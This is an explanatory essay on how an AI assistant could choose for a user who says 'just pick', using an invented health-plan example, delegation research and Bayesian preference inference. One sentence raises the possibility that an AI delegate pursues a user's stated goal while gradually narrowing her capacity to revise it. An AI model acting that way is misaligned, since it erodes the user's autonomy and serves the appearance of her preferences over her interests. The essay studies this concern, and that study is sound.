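# What an AI assistant should aim for when a user says "just pick"

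## The request to "just pick" and three things an assistant could aim for

Users often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT to choose a restaurant, a laptop or a flight for them, and sometimes they give no preferences. For example, someone who must choose one of three health plans by Friday may paste the offers into the chat and type "just pick one". This is a handover, a request in which the user asks the assistant to choose and declines to state preferences. The option the assistant selects is its pick.

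A handover is hard because an assistant normally takes its aim from the request. A user who wants the cheapest plan that covers a particular doctor has given the assistant a goal, and the user can check afterwards whether the assistant met it. A user who types "just pick one" has asked only for the choosing itself. Any of the three plans would satisfy that request, and so would a coin toss. Most people who hand over a choice presumably hope for something better than a coin toss, so the assistant has to aim at something that the user has not named. There are three main candidates:

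- Inferred preferences are what the assistant estimates the user would choose or rank highest, judging from past choices, context and similar people.
- Reported satisfaction is what the user says about the pick, at once or later.
- Long-run interests are how well the user's life goes over time as a result of the pick. This target needs a standard for a life going well, and people disagree about the standard.

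### Agents that already buy and book

A poorly aimed pick from a chatbot that only gives advice does the user little harm, since the user still has to act on it. But agents that carry out their own picks are now consumer products. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI had opened its Dots agents, first offered only on a $100 plan, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Meta had launched a rival agent, Muse, in the United States in September. Muse can book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for its user (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026), and it pays with the user's own card (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, 2026).

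More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts within a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026). That figure doesn't measure how many of them let Muse choose anything for them. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) described European research in which consumers seemed comfortable with advice from AI, but most were not yet ready to give an agent control of their money. Similarly, when the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked people about "predictive shopping", which relies on large data sets about their previous choices, most preferred to do the choosing themselves (*Choosing Not to Choose*, 2014).

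Both companies have added a check before the agent acts on its pick. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. Muse works behind a separate system called Sentinel, which, according to Constantin, allows low-risk tasks and stops to ask before anything consequential. These checks determine whether the agent may act, but they leave open how it should choose the option it submits for approval. A user who has typed "just pick one" may approve whatever appears.

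Companies have much more than groceries in mind for these agents. OpenAI's *LifeVal*, a benchmark of how well AI helps people with everyday tasks, includes finding childcare and managing finances, where what an assistant aims for when it picks could matter a good deal.

### Dana's health plan

Dana and all the numbers about her are invented. She has to choose one of three health plans, A, B or C, and tells her assistant to pick. The assistant uses its record of her past choices and information about the plans to estimate three things for each plan: the chance that she would have chosen it herself, the rating out of 10 that she would give it on the day of the pick, and her expected yearly cost, meaning premiums plus average out-of-pocket spending on care.

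| Target | What the assistant estimates | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred preferences | Chance that Dana would have chosen the plan | 60% | 25% | 15% | A |
| Reported satisfaction | Dana's same-day rating out of 10 | 7 | 9 | 6 | B |
| Long-run interests | Dana's expected yearly cost | $4,000 | $4,600 | $3,200 | C |

An assistant that aims at inferred preferences picks A, which has the highest figure in the first row. One that aims at reported satisfaction picks B, and one that aims at long-run interests, using cost as a rough measure of them, picks C. The assistant has the same facts in all three cases and makes no mistake in any of them, so its choices differ only because its aim does.

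Plan A ranks second on both rating and cost. The only reason to pick it is that Dana would probably have chosen it, though there is a 40% chance that she would have chosen something else. She would be happiest to hear about plan B, but it costs her $1,400 a year more than plan C. Plan C saves her $800 a year compared with A, but she is the least likely to choose it and would like it least on the day. These figures would make sense if, for example, A resembles the plan Dana has now, B comes with attractive extras, and C has a low premium and a high deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts to pay.

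An assistant could also combine the targets, but it would then need a rate for trading one against another. Moving from C to B costs $1,400 more and adds three rating points, or about $467 a point, and somebody has to decide whether a point on Dana's scale is worth that much. The assistant can't work out the rate from the request to "just pick" alone.

The example uses health insurance because people find that choice difficult. Medical Xpress (2016) reported research on American shoppers who lacked information, had a limited understanding of insurance or wanted to avoid the hassle. Their mistakes cost them hundreds or even thousands of dollars, whether they had a few plans or several dozen. A gap of $800 or $1,400 between Dana's plans is therefore plausible. In the same year, the economists Jason Abaluck and Jonathan Gruber wrote of "ongoing concern" over how well consumers choose in these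 markets, and found little evidence on solutions. Their abstract appears in *Policies to help individuals choose the best health plan*, a post by the American doctors' group PNHP.

### What each target leaves out

Inferred preferences don't show whether the choice would have been a good one. The 60% is a forecast of Dana's behaviour, which may include errors. Medical Xpress described "choice inertia", in which people make a sensible first choice and then fail to reconsider it when new information arrives. If Dana has renewed the same kind of plan for years without looking at it, her record will point strongly to plan A, and the assistant will repeat her inattention. Economists who study choice and welfare have long distinguished what people choose from what benefits them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) credits behavioural welfare economics, which accounts for predictable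 errors, with distinguishing an observed choice from "the conditions under which a choice genuinely benefits the chooser".

Reported satisfaction leaves out whatever the user does not know when she gives the rating. On the day of the pick, Dana has not received a bill or tried to see a specialist. Her 9 for plan B is an honest report of how the plan looks to her. A rating after twelve months might be quite different, so anyone who adopts this target must also decide when to ask. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models that serve their users' well-being, describes assistants' current default manner as that of a "compliant concierge". It recommends making longer-term outcomes a target in their own right, "rather than assuming that short-run satisfaction reliably proxies them".

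An assistant that aims for the user's long-run interests can leave out the user's own view. The table uses expected cost as a crude substitute for those interests, which are much wider. Expected cost averages healthy and sick years, so it hides how expensive a bad year could get. It also leaves out whether Dana keeps her doctor, how many hours she spends on the phone with the insurer, and how much a high deductible would worry her. An assistant that considered these might find that A or B served her better. Dana might also have good reasons for preferring A that aren't in the assistant's data.

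Still, the extra $800 a year that A costs over C could be a real loss to Dana. *Brave New World* (Sunstein, 2025) uses the economists' term "internalities" for costs that people impose on their future selves, and sees AI "choice engines" as a way to help consumers avoid them. The extra $800 is an internality if Dana would have chosen A out of habit, but if she would have chosen it to keep her doctor, she is paying for something she values. The table doesn't distinguish these cases, because it would show a 60% chance of choosing A in both.

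The three targets would coincide for a user who always chose what was best for her in the long run and whose ratings always tracked it. An assistant would need only one estimate to serve her. The targets lead to different picks for Dana because neither her choices nor her same-day ratings match the cost figure. With a real user, the assistant's own estimates would also add errors.

### Defaults, overrides, active choice and libertarian paternalism

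Long before AI agents existed, economists and lawyers studied a closely related problem, in which an employer or government has to arrange options for people who may not choose among them. Four of their terms also apply here.

A default is the option a person gets if they do nothing. If a company enrols new employees in a pension plan unless they opt out, enrolment is the default. *Active Choosing versus Default Rules*, The Regulatory Review's account of a seminar by Sunstein, distinguishes "mass" default rules, which are the same for everyone, from "personalized" ones, which depend on the individual. An assistant's pick can work as a personalised default, but it doesn't have to. If the assistant recommends plan A to Dana, nothing happens until she replies. If it enrols her in plan A and gives her until Friday to change her mind, A is her default, and she could stay in it just because she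 was too busy to respond.

A user overrides a pick or a default by rejecting or changing it. Dana overrides the pick if she tells the assistant to take plan B instead. How well this protects her depends on whether she notices the pick, understands it and has time to change it.

In active choice, the person must choose and no default is supplied, as when an enrolment form will not go through until Dana ticks one of three boxes. Sunstein argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* that this arrangement is not neutral, even though the person does all the choosing. Some people would rather leave a choice to someone they trust, and an institution that makes them choose anyway overrides that wish, which Sunstein calls "choice-requiring paternalism". An assistant that answered every "just pick" with a list of options would be open to the same complaint. In *Default Rules Are Better Than Active Choosing (Often)*,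 Sunstein (2017) decides between defaults and active choice case by case, by weighing the benefits and drawbacks of each.

Libertarian paternalism means steering people towards what is better for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) defended the idea with examples that include savings and consumer protection. The definition depends heavily on what "better for them" means, and Sunstein has since restated the central goal as to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves", a phrase from his 2008 book with Thaler. An assistant that enrols Dana in plan C because it will save her money, and lets her switch, fits the definition. If it enrols her in plan A because she would have chosen A anyway, it still sets a default she can override, but it isn't trying to improve on her choice. Critics have raised several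 objections to libertarian paternalism, which apply mainly to the target of long-run interests.

### Why lunch is easy and a health plan is not

Most handovers are unlike Dana's. Suppose she asks the assistant to pick her lunch. It orders the noodle soup she usually has, she says it was good, and her life goes on much as it would have otherwise. The soup does well on all three targets. Even if a salad would have been slightly better for her, or she would have been slightly happier with a curry, aiming at the wrong target does very little harm, and she can order something else tomorrow.

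Three features of a choice can make the targets differ or make a difference between them matter. The most obvious is the stakes. When the options differ by $1,400 a year, a small error in Dana's judgement can cost her more than a month of lunches, and what she would have chosen may differ greatly from what would serve her. Many high-stakes choices also have delayed consequences, which a rating given the same day barely reflects.

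Reversibility matters because overriding a pick helps only while the choice can still be changed. In the United States, a buyer usually can't change health plans until the next yearly enrolment period, barring events such as a marriage or a new job. Dana may discover in March that plan B was a poor bargain and still pay for it until December. If she could return the option at any time, the assistant could easily correct the pick using her later reports, and its initial target would matter less.

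Repetition can turn a trivial choice into a serious one. If the assistant keeps ordering a lunch that costs $4 more than one Dana would like just as well, the difference over 250 working days is $1,000, more than the yearly gap between plans A and C. A year of salty lunches might also harm Dana's health, even though a single one would not. A control that checks each action separately and allows low-risk ones could let every one of those orders through.

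Repeated picks also affect the assistant's later estimates. Constantin reported that Muse remembers preferences across sessions. With that kind of memory, an agent may by summer treat a lunch that Dana merely accepted in spring as evidence of what she likes. Her tastes may also shift, since people come to like some things partly by having them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* raises the further possibility that an AI delegate could act on a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing the person's capacity to revise it. In that case, the assistant could get better at predicting Dana's choices without her being any better off.

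## Working out what the user has handed over and whether to ask again

An assistant has to work out what the user has handed over before it can aim at any of the three targets. Dana may have typed "just pick one" because the three health plans look equally good to her. Or she may care a lot about keeping her doctor but have no patience left for reading the offers. A coin toss would do no harm in the first case, but in the second she could lose her doctor.

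### Picking, choosing and second-order decisions

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in a 1977 paper. A person chooses when she takes an option because she prefers it to the others, and picks when she takes one without such a preference. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of a bowl of identical-looking sweets from which you may take only one. You want a sweet but have no reason to take any particular one. Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, finds this kind of picking throughout ordinary life, from grocery shops to the voting booth, and likes that it is easier than choosing. Picking in this sense is narrower than what an assistant does when a user says "just pick", because the assistant may have plenty of reasons for the option it takes.

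People who are indifferent can pick without help, so most handovers need another explanation. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) offer one in *Second-Order Decisions*. They define a second-order decision as a strategy for avoiding an ordinary decision or making it easier, such as following a rule, keeping to a routine, flipping a coin or delegating. A sensible strategy keeps down the combined burden of deciding and of the errors that result. The burden of deciding includes time, money, boredom, anxiety and the prospect of regret.

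Suppose Dana would need three hours to choose a plan carefully, and she values her time at $30 an hour. Even then, her plan would be $50 a year worse than the best one, so choosing for herself would cost her $140 in the first year. If the assistant's pick takes none of her time and is $100 worse than the best plan, letting it choose would cost her $100. She does better by delegating, even though the assistant picks a worse plan than she would.

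Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit define an error as a suboptimal outcome, whatever the criteria for optimality. Their account can therefore explain why Dana delegates, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should aim for. If she would have chosen plan A, picking plan C is an error judged by her inferred preferences but a success judged by cost.

They also describe a range of delegates, from consultants who only advise to trustees with full authority, and note that people often signal which they want through subtle cues. "Just pick one" is an unclear cue, because Dana might want a recommendation or might expect the agent to enrol her. Unless she has told the agent to enrol her, the cautious reading is that she has handed over the selection but kept the final say.

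### Five meanings of "just pick"

If Dana says "just pick" about three near-identical phone chargers, she is probably indifferent. A wrong choice would do her no harm, so the assistant should take whichever charger will arrive first without asking again. It should be more suspicious of the same words when she is talking about health plans, because a user who claims not to care may care a great deal. She could call the plans "all the same" without having noticed that two of them differ by $1,400 a year. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit observe that people also pick when the differences are so large or confusing that they don't know where to begin.

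A user who wants to save effort has preferences and could state them, but finds it too much trouble. She is handing over only the reading and comparing, and would normally be happy with whatever she would have chosen herself. The assistant can therefore reasonably aim for what it infers she prefers, using her past choices as evidence.

When a user doesn't know enough to choose, the assistant should rely on what it knows about the options instead of predicting what the user would pick. Dana may know that she wants to keep her doctor and avoid a bill she can't pay, but have no idea which plan would achieve that. *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism* (Sunstein, 2014) describes a man who expects to choose his retirement plan badly and would rather have a specialist's default. An assistant that predicted his choice would give him the bad plan he wanted to avoid. If the assistant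 asks Dana anything, it should ask about her life, such as how often she sees a doctor, because she can answer that without understanding deductibles.

Some users know enough to choose but want to avoid responsibility for the choice, or the regret that would follow a bad result. Asking such a user whether she prefers a low premium or a low deductible gives that responsibility back to her, so a question of fact is easier on her.

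Finally, the user may not have formed a preference yet. Someone planning her first trip to Japan may not know whether she would enjoy a week of temples. The assistant can't infer a preference she doesn't have, and if it asks, she may make up an answer that changes before she travels. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit list small steps among their strategies, such as taking evening classes to see whether law is interesting. An assistant could similarly book two nights instead of ten, or choose a refundable ticket. It could also help the user work out what she wants, but that takes more of her time than she has offered.

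The table lists clues that an assistant could look for. They are guesses from the motives themselves, and most of them are weak.

| Meaning of "just pick" | Clues | How the clues can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | The options are nearly identical, or the user has happily taken different ones before | She hasn't noticed that the options differ |
| Saving effort | She is in a hurry, and her past choices are consistent | The consistency comes from never having looked at alternatives |
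| Lack of knowledge | She has asked what the terms mean, or has never bought such a thing | She knows the subject well and finds only this offer unclear |
| Avoiding responsibility or regret | She has already compared the options at length, or the choice affects someone else | People also go back and forth when they have no settled preference |
| Preferences not yet formed | Her reasons change from message to message | She knows what she wants but lacks the words for it |

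Several motives can lie behind one handover. Dana could easily be both confused by deductibles and afraid of getting it wrong.

### When people let others choose

People delegate more when a choice feels difficult, as Steffel and Williams found in *Delegating Decisions* (2018). They offered 366 students free earphones and let them choose between two options or leave the choice to the experimenter. When the options were earbuds and over-the-head headphones, 11% delegated, compared with 28% when both options were earbuds, one silver and one grey.

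In an online scenario about choosing a new doctor, 44% of participants delegated the choice when each candidate was better in one main respect, compared with 29% when one candidate was better in both. The importance of the choice made no reliable difference. Participants who read that they could switch doctors freely delegated at a similar rate to those who read that they would have to stay for a year or pay to leave. An assistant should therefore not take a handover as a sign that the user thinks little is at stake.

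Wording also affected how difficult a choice felt. Steffel and Williams asked 296 students to imagine a neck injury and a decision about surgery. Of those who read about the treatments in plain language, 20% wanted the doctor to decide, compared with 38% of those who read the same information in medical jargon. Insurance offers are also full of jargon, so an assistant might prevent some handovers by restating the options in plain words. The user would take a minute to read them and wouldn't have to answer anything.

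Steffel and Williams conclude that people delegate choices mainly to avoid responsibility for them. In a pilot study, 196 people imagined getting an ice cream that they disliked. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their own responsibility at 5.9 if they had chosen the flavour and 4.5 if they had let the server choose. In a later experiment, anticipated regret about one's own decision directly predicted delegation, but anticipated disappointment with the outcome did not. People also delegated difficult choices to others with no special expertise, so delegation is weak evidence that the user trusts the assistant's knowledge.

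People seem to want to avoid blame more when a choice affects someone else. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'* describes earlier experiments by Steffel and her collaborators, in which people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when making it for someone else as when making it for themselves. A user who says "pick a hotel for my parents" may be worried that the parents will complain.

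Servers and doctors can take some of the blame, but it is unclear how much of it users expect software to take. Giving up a choice doesn't reliably prevent regret. Sunstein cites research by Jeffrey Brown and colleagues that found more regret among people who had accepted a default than among those who had chosen actively.

Some evidence also suggests that people delegate too little. In *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), participants guessed which of two shapes would win them £10 or, in other rounds, save them from losing £10. The outcomes were random, so participants were right about half of the time. They could instead let an algorithm guess, after seeing its success rate and fee. Delegating had the higher expected payoff on half of the trials, but participants delegated on only about 29%. They kept control on 47% to 48% of the trials where they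 should have delegated, and delegated on about 5% of those where they should not have. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how accurate participants thought they were, so overconfidence doesn't explain it.

Guessing a shape takes a moment, so delegation saved these participants almost no effort, whereas Dana would save an afternoon. Still, if people tend to keep choices for themselves, a user who gives one up probably has a reason. She may also not miss it much. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2020), in *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, found that having a choice increased people's satisfaction with financial gains but not with losses, and choosing a health plan is largely a choice among costs.

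What people are willing to hand to an AI agent depends on the task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before, asking each to judge one scenario from each of nine areas of life, with 45 scenarios in total. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than mental health, physical health and professional work. They wanted more automation where they trusted the agent, had used AI for that task before or expected to save money, and less where they thought it would make the activity less fulfilling. Privacy concerns varied a lot between tasks but were not independently associated with how much automation people wanted.

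In their open-ended answers, many respondents were happy for an agent to do most of the work as long as a person kept some oversight or the final decision. That supports the cautious reading of "just pick one", though the respondents were judging imagined situations without a real deadline.

People can get worse results when they keep the control they prefer. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. In one game each player had an AI advisor that proposed offers, in another a coach that commented on the player's own offers, and in the third a delegate that could act by itself. Of the participants, 44% liked the advisor best and only 19% the delegate. Yet the groups' total gains rose significantly only when players had access to the delegate.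 The AI's proposals were better than the players' own in every version, but players with an advisor or a coach often changed or ignored them.

This is good evidence that human review can make an outcome worse, at least in a stylised game. It only partly applies to handovers, because the researchers had told every player what each chip was worth to them. That gave the AI a clear target, which an assistant picking Dana's health plan lacks. Also, the significant gain was for the groups as a whole, and the evidence that individuals did better by delegating was only suggestive.

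### Whether asking again is paternalistic

An assistant that is unsure what the user meant can ask her. Sunstein objects to institutions that make people choose against their wishes, and extends the objection to gentler methods, such as asking people whether they want to choose or take a default. Sunstein sees considerable appeal in this method because it leaves people free to do either, but it still takes time and effort, and some people would rather not face even that question. Asking it after a handover is also pointless. Dana has already said that she doesn't want to choose, so an assistant that replies "Would you like to choose, or shall I?" is ignoring her answer.

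Sunstein argues that the usual reasons for respecting people's choices also apply when they choose not to choose. Defenders of freedom of choice hold that people know best what is good for them, or that people have a right to run their own lives even if they run them badly. Both claims apply to someone who leaves her insurance to someone else so she can focus on her work. Sunstein also sees no general reason to think that people are especially bad at deciding when not to choose. Since people tend to be overconfident, they might be unusually reliable when they admit that someone else would do better.

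Sunstein thinks that whether making people choose is paternalistic depends on the reason for doing it. An assistant that asks Dana about her doctor because it needs the answer to pick well is doing what she asked. If it asks because it believes adults ought to choose their own insurance, it is overriding her judgement for her own good. The question is just as much trouble for her either way, so a good motive alone doesn't justify asking.

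An assistant still has reasons to return some choices to the user, and Sunstein grants several of them. The user may lack a fact that would change her mind about handing over the choice. She may also give too much weight to ten minutes of tedium today and too little to a year of higher bills. Opponents of paternalism would usually respond to such mistakes by giving her information. An assistant can do this by telling Dana that the plans differ by up to $1,400 a year, and it can still pick one if she doesn't reply.

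Other choices are so central to a life that a person arguably can't give them away. Sunstein mentions religious convictions and the choice of a spouse, and admits it is hard to say where the category ends. If a user asks which of two people to marry, the assistant can help her think, but it would be strange for it to just pick one, as it might pick her lunch. People also learn and develop preferences by choosing. This is a weak reason to refuse to make a single choice for a user, but a stronger one when she hands over nearly all of them.

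### What one more question is worth

For decisions that matter more than lunch but less than marriage, an assistant can weigh the benefits of asking a question against the drawbacks. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected result of the best action after hearing the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give, minus the expected result of the best action without asking.

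Suppose that 70% of users like Dana want plan X, 30% want plan Y, and the wrong plan costs them $200. If the assistant doesn't ask, it should pick X, for an expected loss of 0.30 × $200 = $60. If it can ask one question whose answer points to the right plan 90% of the time, following that answer reduces the expected loss to 0.10 × $200 = $20. The question is worth $40, so the assistant should ask if the user would pay less than that to avoid the time, irritation and worry of answering. If a wrong pick costs only $2, as it might with lunch, the same question is worth 40 cents and the assistant should just order.

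In a case with two options and equally costly mistakes, the rule is:

value of the question = cost of a wrong pick × (share of users who want the less popular option − share of answers that mislead)

If answers mislead 30% of the time or more, asking doesn't help here, because the assistant would do at least as well by picking X whatever the user said. Answers may well be that unreliable when the user doesn't understand the options or has no settled preference. Dana's answer about whether she favours a high deductible may be little more than noise, but she can probably say more reliably whether she expects an operation next year.

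A small question can be worth asking if the answer will be used many times. If one answer about what Dana likes to eat guides 250 lunches and makes each one worth 40 cents more, the answer is worth $100.

When a user says "just pick", that is evidence that they find questions burdensome. Park, Donahue and Raghavan reason in *When to Ask a Question* that users would state all their preferences at the start if doing so were no burden. Explicitly declining to state them is a stronger signal than merely leaving them out, so the assistant should raise its estimate of the burden.

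But the assistant can't tell from the handover how much the user minds answering, because the user may be wrong about the stakes. Suppose Dana believes the wrong plan would cost her only $20. She would then value the question at $4, so her refusal shows only that she would rather lose $4 than answer. If the wrong plan would actually cost her $200, she might gladly answer once she knew. A good follow-up question therefore includes the stakes. If only plan A covers her current doctor, the assistant could tell her that A costs $800 a year more than C and ask whether she needs to keep that doctor. Her reply would also show whether she prefers A for a reason or out of habit.

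### Users with unusual preferences

A question can help users on average and still leave some of them worse off. In the example, asking gains users $40 on average. Users who want Y gain $180 on average, because they lose $200 for certain without the question and an average of $20 with it. Users who want X lose nothing if the assistant doesn't ask, but they lose an average of $20 if it does, because some of them give a misleading answer.

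When the minority is small enough, asking no longer helps on average. Suppose only 50 users in 1,000 want Y and answers are still right 90% of the time. Then 45 of the 50 will say they want Y, but so will 95 of the 950 who want X. An assistant that minimises the average loss would pick X for everyone, so the question would be useless and all 50 would get the wrong plan.

Park and colleagues derive a similar result from a mathematical model. In the model, each user has a list of yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, though individuals differ from their group at random. The assistant may ask about some items before it guesses the rest. Each question takes away as much value for the user as one correct guess adds. When 90% of users belong to one group and the list is short, asking nothing gives the best average result, but members of the smaller group then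 get output that suits the majority.

The researchers also used real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, and set the penalty for each question at 0.3 of the value of a correct guess. Average welfare was highest with four questions. As they gave more weight to the worst-served users, the best number rose to nine and then to ten, which means asking about every kind. This depended on the penalty being small. In the mathematical model, where the penalty for a question equals the value of a correct guess, giving very heavy weight to the worst-served users eventually brings the best number back down to zero.

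The model assumes that answering a question is equally burdensome for all users, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, but a handover suggests that the burden varies. A user with unusual tastes who types "just pick" may have the most to gain from a question she has asked not to get. The assistant can at least use its one question where following the majority's taste would do the most harm. Suppose 2% of users have a nut allergy, and the assistant would otherwise order them a dish with nuts, doing $1,000 worth of harm to each. A reliable question about allergies is then worth $20 per user on average, far more than one about soup or salad, and the assistant has to ask it only once.

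### Assistants that recognise ambiguity and answer anyway

Language models have tended to ask few clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has a different answer for each film version. Most models recognised the ambiguous questions, often 60% to 80% of them, when asked directly whether a question was ambiguous. But when they were just given the question, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so in only about 5% of ambiguous cases. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

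The recognition figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. The models are also old now, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest. Su and Cardie suggest that training is responsible, since it rewards responses people rate as helpful and may do little to reward requests for clarification.

A newer study, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), found much the same in agents that research a topic and write a report. The researchers removed details from research questions and gave the vaguer questions to three agents, one of which ran on GPT-5.4. The agents often failed to notice that something was missing, and when they did notice, they often filled the gap with assumptions from their training instead of asking. Their reports met the original need less well, but their citations remained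 as accurate as before. An assistant could fail Dana in the same way, by giving correct facts about a plan that doesn't suit her.

Wen and colleagues also looked at what people leave out. In the logs of three junior researchers, they found 203 cases in which someone rewrote a question after seeing the agent's answer. In 176 of them, the final version contained information missing from the first. So users sometimes omit a detail because they don't yet know it matters, rather than to save typing. Three people are a small sample, but their behaviour is a reason to treat a user who has merely left something out differently from one who has declined to say more.

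Neither study tested users who had declined to say more, and for many of them an immediate pick is the right response. But an assistant that hardly ever asks will choose the health plan with as few questions as the lunch, even though a bad health plan does more harm.

Training can improve how an assistant asks questions. Pranav M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details and had a small language model question a simulated user about them. They rewarded the model for the share of hidden details it recovered, and some of the simulated users ran out of patience. They compared the trained assistant with the untrained version in 456 sessions with 76 people, who each tried to reproduce a reference image. The trained assistant got significantly closer to the image with significantly fewer questions, and the sessions took less time. But these participants could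 look at the picture to answer any question, which Dana can't do if she has never thought about what she wants from a health plan.

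## Aiming at the user's inferred preferences

Whatever questions the assistant has asked, it still has to pick. If it aims at Dana's inferred preferences, it picks the plan she would have picked herself.

Families already use this standard when a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia. The relative who decides should usually apply "substituted judgement", which means making the decision the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that this is the right decision. The moral claim needs a separate defence when the person is awake and competent but tired of reading insurance offers.

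One defence of this target is that Dana hands over the work but keeps her authority. If the assistant picks what she would have chosen, she gets the same result and saves an afternoon. The assistant also doesn't need a theory of what makes a life go well. Somebody has to decide how many dollars it is worth to keep a doctor, and under this target Dana decides, through her past choices, rather than the company that built the assistant. AI researchers study a similar idea under the name "assistance games". *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists its principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

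This defence fails when a user hands over a choice because she expects to choose badly, as with the man who wanted a specialist's retirement plan.

### From past choices to a pick

Suppose that plan A covers Dana's doctor and plan C doesn't, but A costs $800 a year more. For simplicity, this example ignores plan B and assumes there are only two kinds of people. "Keepers" would pay up to $1,600 a year to stay with their doctor, so A is worth $800 more to them than C. "Savers" would pay nothing to stay, so A is worth $800 less to them than C.

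The assistant starts with a prior, its estimate before it looks at Dana's own record. Say that 20% of people like her are keepers.

Next it needs a model of how preferences lead to choices. A common one is the noisy-choice formula:

P(a | θ) = exp(β × u(a, θ)) ÷ Σ exp(β × u(b, θ))

Here θ (theta) stands for a person's preferences, in this case keeper or saver, and P(a | θ) is the chance that someone with those preferences chooses option a. The option's value to her in dollars is u(a, θ). The term exp is the exponential function, and Σ sums over every option b on offer. The number β (beta) measures how reliably she takes what she values more. When β is zero she chooses at random, and when it is very large she always takes the best option. With β at 0.0014 per dollar, a difference of $800 makes her about three times as likely to choose the better plan as the worse one. A keeper then takes the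 plan with her doctor 75% of the time, and a saver takes it 25% of the time.

Bayes' rule combines the prior with what Dana did:

P(θ | c) = P(c | θ) × P(θ) ÷ Σ P(c | θ′) × P(θ′)

P(θ) is the prior, c is the choice the assistant observed, and P(θ | c) is the updated estimate. The sum runs over all the preferences θ′ Dana might have. If she faced the same trade-off last year and took the plan with her doctor, the product is 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 for keepers and 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 for savers. The chance that she is a keeper is 0.15 ÷ 0.35, or 43%.

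Finally, the assistant works out the expected value of each plan and picks the highest:

EV(a) = Σ P(θ | c) × u(a, θ)

| Times Dana took the plan with her doctor | Chance that she is a keeper | Expected value of A compared with C | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | −$480 | C |
| 1 | 43% | −$114 | C |
| 2 | 69% | +$308 | A |
| 3 | 87% | +$594 | A |

The pick with the highest expected value isn't always the one Dana would most likely have made. Suppose she has since started a long treatment with her doctor, so a keeper in her position would now pay $4,000 to stay. Plan A is then worth $3,200 more than C to a keeper and still $800 less to a saver. With one past choice on record, A's expected value is about $900 higher than C's, although Dana is more likely to be a saver, who would choose C. Expected value is usually the better guide because it accounts for how much a wrong pick would cost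 her.

The table also shows how much the pick depends on the prior. When a user has at most one past choice on record, the assistant picks C, even if she is a keeper. If only 5% of people were keepers, Dana would need three past choices before the assistant picked A. So when data are scarce, the assistant tends to pick whatever is popular, and the rarer a user's taste, the more evidence it needs before it picks what she wants.

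### Written instructions or past choices

Some users have left instructions as well as a record of choices. Dana may have typed "I care most about cost" into the assistant's settings months ago. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested which kind of evidence helps an agent more.

The researchers recruited American adults online, of whom 296 finished the experiment and 267 were included in the analysis. Each person chose between two lotteries 13 times and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agents' predictions. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received only the first 13 choices, and another received only the instructions. Bonus payments could depend on what either agent chose, so people had a reason to write clearly.

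The agent with past choices correctly predicted 74% of the new ones, and the agent with instructions predicted 71%. Guessing would get 50%, but an agent with no information about the person got 65%. Most of the agents' improvement over guessing therefore came from information about how people in general choose.

Two past choices worked as well as the written instructions, as long as they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to expose inconsistencies. Two choices from easy pairs, such as those where one lottery was plainly better, raised the match only to 68%. An assistant should likewise learn more about Dana from one close decision than from a dozen obvious ones.

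Ellis and Huang trace the gap to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. They had Claude read each person's first 13 choices and write the instructions instead. An agent that followed Claude's instructions got 73%, which was not significantly different from the result for the agent that saw the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own. The information can evidently be put into text, but people didn't write it down. Who writes the instructions also matters, since those written by GPT-5.4 did no better than people's own.

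Choices had the largest advantage for people who violated the standard theory of rational choice under risk. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, yet prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30, even though the second pair is just the first with both chances divided by four. People who showed no such reversals did about as well with instructions as with choices. The advantage of choices was about six percentage points larger among people who showed all four reversals the test could detect, perhaps because their preferences have more parts to explain.

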